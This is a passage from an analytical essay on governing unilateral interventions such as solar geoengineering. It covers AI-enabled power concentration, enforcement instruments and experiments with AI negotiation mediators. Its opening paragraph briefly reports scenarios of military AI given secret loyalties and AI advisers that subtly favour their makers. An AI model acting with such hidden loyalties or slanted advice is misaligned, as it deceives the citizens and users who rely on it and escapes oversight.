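The complaint about retained power could become the most serious of the three when a fix depends on very powerful AI. 80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could use AI to gain political control. The group could give military AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appeared to obey the law while serving the group. AI companies could come to supply most of a government's revenue, giving it less reason to care about its citizens. People who relied on AI advisers might also receive advice that subtly favoured the companies that built those advisers.

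If AI replaced soldiers, officials and workers, strikes and uprisings would lose most of their force. Death also limits how long a dictator can rule, but 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could continue to carry out a dictator's wishes indefinitely.

An actor's initial good intentions offer limited protection against later misuse of its power. People behave well partly because others can reward or punish them, and an actor with overwhelming power would largely escape that pressure. Its subordinates might hide bad news. If it had done something questionable to gain power, it would have a motive to persuade itself that the next such act was justified too. Even if it treated everyone well, they would still depend on its goodwill.

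Such an actor would also find it hard to give up its power. It could always hand over control next year, but once it did, it might never get control back. If it believed it was using the power well, waiting would seem the cautious choice every year. A promise to step down is therefore more credible if somebody else can enforce it.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentration might reduce other dangers. A sole developer would have no competitors pressing it to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to technologies that could kill millions. But the race to become that developer could make everyone take greater risks. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether concentration would make other AI risks better or worse overall, and thinks many of the routes to extreme power it describes are speculative.

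Several competing projects could restrain each other and would have to sell useful services to stay in business. But more actors would then be able to make a harmful decision alone. Sharing control of one project avoids some of this problem, as long as no single member can decide who else has power.

### Rules and who could enforce them

The proposed instruments for controlling unilateral fixes prevent different things, and most depend on the cooperation of the countries they are meant to restrain. The table shows how they apply to solar geoengineering.

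| Instrument | What it could prevent | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Development and deployment by members | Each member, within its borders | Capable countries may stay out |
| Duty of precaution | Risky acts without evidence of safety | Courts whose authority states accept | No court can ground a superpower's aircraft |
| Approval by vote | Cooling that too few voters support | The voting countries together | Countries able to act alone must accept defeat |
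| Liability and compensation | Losses without payment | Courts, or a fund that collects money in advance | Payment does not stop the act |
| Staged deployment with outside monitors | Secret increases and some unnoticed harm | Anyone with power to refuse the next stage | Small stages reveal little about large ones |

The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement campaign wants governments to commit not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents, or deploy technology developed by others, and to oppose making it an accepted policy option in international bodies. By January 2026, more than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed its open letter. African environment ministers have called for a non-use mechanism, and Mexico has announced a ban on experiments. According to *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, from the Alliance for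 Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, the European Parliament called for a non-use agreement in December 2023.

A ban would answer all three complaints if everyone joined, because nobody would have the capability. But the pursuit of strategic advantage that Lazard describes gives the most capable countries a reason to refuse. The campaign cites the moratorium on mining in Antarctica as a precedent. The moratorium is encouraging evidence that states can agree to hold back, but one country's mine, unlike its geoengineering, would not change temperatures everywhere else.

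*From moratorium to mandate*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, supports a moratorium on deployment but also supports continued publicly funded research, because countries without their own experts could struggle to detect a secret programme or judge a deployer's claims. The campaign responds that research builds momentum towards deployment, and that its five measures would not restrict ordinary atmospheric and climate science.

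Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue that international law already points towards non-use of solar geoengineering. The precautionary principle ordinarily restrains a dangerous activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They reason that only full-scale deployment could provide that evidence, so nobody can obtain it safely. *Precaution Means Non-Use*, a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement post also led by Wewerinke-Singh, cites a 2025 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, which confirmed that customary law obliges all states to prevent significant environmental harm. The post adds that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has reversed the burden of proof in environmental cases, so a developer would have to show that its technology was safe.

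States cannot dismiss the duty to prevent harm, but whether that duty requires a complete ban is more open to dispute. Warming is dangerous too, and *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) notes the irony that geoengineering was first proposed as a precaution. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that the danger of warming is a reason to cut emissions, not to add a second experiment on the climate. They are right that governments should cut emissions first, but their argument helps less in deciding what governments should do if they have already failed to cut them enough.

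A vote such as Weitzman's would address consent directly, at least among governments. The non-use campaign objects that non-binding consultation is not consent, and that Indigenous peoples have a right to free, prior and informed consent. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues reply that democracies apply such a demanding standard only in a few cases, such as medical research. If voters could also lower the level of intervention later, they would have some power to correct it, although the deployer would still own the aircraft.

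Liability works best when a victim can prove who caused a loss. Horton, Reynolds and colleagues suggest that a compensation fund could avoid the need for this proof, for example by paying any country whose rainfall fell below an agreed level. Someone would have to decide how much money to collect, and Bronsther and Xu's estimate of the side effects covers too wide a range to give much guidance. If the deployer paid only after harm occurred, a powerful deployer might refuse to pay.

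Staged deployment would begin with a little cooling and increase it only if outside monitors found no serious harm. For the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), more than 250 people helped develop four scenarios for 2036, and 22 experts assessed what might happen. The report found that independent monitoring would be useful to every country, whether it wanted to promote geoengineering or prevent it. The experts thought deployment was defensible only alongside faster emissions cuts, and the report adds that there must be a credible way to end deployment.

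However, if only full-scale deployment can reveal the effects on the climate, other countries would mainly learn from early stages how the particles behave and whether the deployer reports honestly. These stages would let them correct the project only if someone other than the deployer decided whether to continue.

### Using AI to reach agreements

AI could also make agreements easier to reach instead of making them unnecessary. Negotiators often hide what they would accept, because an opponent who knew this could demand more. A trusted AI mediator could hear each side's terms privately and reveal only whether a deal was possible. If the talks failed, neither side would learn the other's limits.

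Suppose two laboratories want a joint pause, but one wants it to last six months and the other four. If a mediator always chooses the shorter period, neither gains by lying, because the first cannot lengthen the pause by asking for more and the second already gets what it wants. A price is harder to settle this way, because a seller who overstates the lowest price they would accept may get a higher one, even if the mediator keeps their answer confidential.

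*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports an experiment in which 344 American adults negotiated the sale of an imaginary web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, an AI model acted as a confidential mediator after the bargaining was over. It interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.64 among people who had a mediator and 4.90 among those who didn't.

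The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. It mostly added terms, such as the payment date and help with transferring the domain. People could discuss these openly because the other side could no longer use what they said to change the price. For countries arguing about the climate, the amount of cooling is more like the price than these added terms, so the experiment provides little evidence that AI could settle it. Some of the extra satisfaction may also have come from an interviewer's attention, since the other group had no comparable conversation.

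An AI mediator did less to help people who were already in conflict. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people play a seller in a quarrel over a refund and bad reviews. Another AI played the buyer, and each dispute had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
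| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Inexperienced human | 50 | 58% |

The differences in this table could easily be due to chance. The AI did reduce sellers' negative emotions, as measured by another AI model, and it suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators, but these changes did not reliably produce more agreements.

Groups may find it easier to agree on a statement than on a settlement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a study of 5,734 participants in which an AI system collected people's opinions on political issues and drafted statements for the group. Participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements in 56 percent of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.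 Disagreement fell in groups with the AI but not in groups without a mediator. The AI's statements were no better than the human ones at including minority views, which matters if a minority would bear most of the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that researchers have tested such tools relatively little.

A mediator also cannot make anyone keep an agreement. Checking compliance is a separate task, and even the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for could only report a violation. Other governments would still have to decide whether to punish it.

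None of the participants in these experiments represented a country, commanded an army or had to defend a deal at home. Two studies of negotiations over climate cooling, funded by the British research agency ARIA, suggest that this could matter a lot. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that politics, rivalry and sovereignty tended to outweigh climate concerns, and that negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. A government might also refuse to reveal its real limits to a model built by a rival country's company. And a country that could cheaply get the temperature it wanted by acting alone would have little reason to negotiate, however good the mediator was.
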